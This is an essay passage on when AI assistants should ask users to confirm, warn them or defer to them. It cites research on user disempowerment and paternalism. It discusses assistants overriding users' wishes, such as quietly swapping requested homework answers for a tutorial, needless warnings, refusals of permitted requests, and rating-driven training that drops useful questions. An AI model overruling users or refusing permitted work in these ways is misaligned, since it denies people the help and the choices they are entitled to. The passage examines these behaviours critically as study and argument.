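*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that users' ratings are a poor guide to whether an assistant asks too much or too little. It examined 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai with an Anthropic tool that protects users' privacy by having language models do the analysis. It looked for the potential to disempower someone, which it defined as leaving her with false beliefs, value judgments that are not her own, or actions that don't fit her values.

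Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as a personal crisis, appeared in about one in 300. The potential for disempowerment was greater in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health than in technical ones. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a partner and apparently sent the assistant's words unchanged. A few later expressed regret, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

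Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. People may enjoy having someone else decide for them, or they may have liked something else about those conversations. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and an immediate rating can't reflect later regret. But a developer who trained a model to maximize such ratings could inadvertently teach it to stop asking questions that users would have been glad of a week later.

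If someone has asked an assistant fifty times to script messages to her partner, asking "Are you sure?" before each one would probably do little. Asking what she wants her partner to understand might do more, because it gets her own view into the message. She can also choose to leave the wording to the assistant. Sharma and colleagues do not treat deference as disempowering in itself, and they warn that an AI risks disempowering users if it substitutes its own values for theirs, however good its intentions.

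People seem to accept modest help more readily than being replaced. In *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) studied how 305 people responded to assistants with different levels of initiative in 23 everyday scenarios. Participants broadly accepted what she calls "soft paternalism" but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own, even when they didn't think such actions reduced their autonomy.

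She seems to use the phrase to describe how far an assistant goes, which isn't what Feinberg meant by soft paternalism. So the participants' approval supports a limit on what assistants do unasked, but it doesn't show that people endorse Feinberg's reason for interfering. The participants may also have disliked unrequested actions for reasons other than lost autonomy, such as doubting that the assistant would get them right.

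### What an assistant doesn't know

A financial adviser who has met a client several times has some idea of how she talks when she is calm. An AI assistant may have only one sentence from someone it has never dealt with, so it should often assign a higher *p* than the adviser would. It also has less idea of which question would uncover any mistake.

An assistant could learn more about the user without asking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Behavior Latticing* that people often struggle to explain their needs and motives, even when asked. They built an agent called Dawn that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days and inferred why they behaved as they did. Across 140 ratings of proposed actions, those based on these inferences addressed people's underlying needs significantly better and were about as useful in the short term.

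An assistant that understands a user's motives could ask fewer and better questions, but it could also overrule the user more confidently. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a student who has ChatGPT complete her homework although she wants to learn the subject. She can reconsider if the assistant mentions the conflict once, but if it quietly gives her a tutorial instead of the answers, it has done what Yang's scripted assistant did with the letter. Dawn also had to watch everything on people's screens, which many users would mind more than a few questions.

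An assistant may also have to guess a user's age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. Soft paternalists can accept more interference with a child, whose choices are often less voluntary by Feinberg's test. But if a model infers age from spelling or an interest in cartoons, it will treat some adults as children. Anthropic tells Claude not to assume from inconclusive evidence that someone is a minor. The same caution makes sense when judging whether a user is drunk or in despair, though the user's own words can be good evidence of either, and wrongly assuming that the user is fine could do much more harm.

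### One policy for millions of people

When a developer changes how a model handles a type of request, the change affects everyone who sends a similar one, whereas an adviser's unnecessary question annoys only one client. Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best as a policy.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a million people ask an assistant to cancel a subscription, and one in 1,000 has misunderstood what will happen. Asking each person a question takes ten seconds and reveals half the mistakes. This prevents 500 mistakes but takes about 2,800 hours in total, so it is worthwhile only if the average mistake would waste more than about five and a half hours of a person's time.

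The break-even point would be the same for a thousand users, so the number of users alone is no reason to ask more or less, but it does change the effect of a bad estimate. Human advisers make different mistakes, and a client who dislikes one adviser's habits can try another. A developer that overestimates *r* imposes the same useless question on everyone. But the developer can first test the question on a small group to find out how many people change their minds, which no single adviser could do. It should also check whether those people were mistaken, because otherwise it will count everyone who was scared away by the question as a success.

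A policy that suits most people can still be wrong for a few. A warning that helps beginners is a nuisance to a climber who has already accepted the danger. One warning is tolerable, especially if she can turn off later ones. Refusing to plan the climb because some people who ask are reckless or depressed is harder to justify to her, since nothing she says about herself can change the assistant's answer. The case for refusal is stronger when the harm is death and the assistant has no other way to protect people who are not choosing freely.

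### Arguments for more checking and for less

The best argument for more checking is that agents increasingly act for people instead of only advising them. A person who receives bad advice has a chance to notice before acting on it. If an agent misunderstands her and acts at once, she may not notice the mistake until she sees the result. When the result is permanent, even a small *p* can justify asking first.

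Questions from software may also be less insulting than questions from a person. A prompt shown to everyone who closes an account doesn't reflect a low opinion of any one user, so Shiffrin and Quong would have little to object to. On Cornell's account, an assistant's question could still be insulting, because bringing up a user's past mistakes could express doubt about her, whatever is going on inside the assistant. Tsai argues that giving someone reasons before she has asked for them can also crowd out her own thinking, and an assistant can produce ten reasons in a few seconds.

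The strongest argument for less checking is that asking takes an assistant almost no effort. A human adviser gets tired of repeating himself and can see when a client is losing patience, so he has his own reasons to stop. An assistant can ask for confirmation a hundred times a day without noticing that the user has stopped reading. Unless its developer includes the user's time and attention in *c*, the burden of asking, *c* will look close to zero and almost any question will seem worthwhile.

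An assistant can ask fewer questions without guessing more. It can check for a backup, make an action reversible or show an assumption, which lowers *p* or *L* with little burden on the user. These steps also treat her instruction as settled unless she decides to change it, whereas even a polite question reopens it.

Developers have reason to add warnings if they expect to be blamed for disasters, and to remove them if they sell agents for unattended work. Neither incentive is evidence of what the user stands to lose. Developers could publish how often each kind of question leads people to change an instruction, and how many of those people are still glad of the change a month later. Outsiders could then use these figures to estimate *r*, which would be better evidence than a developer's confidence in its own prompts.
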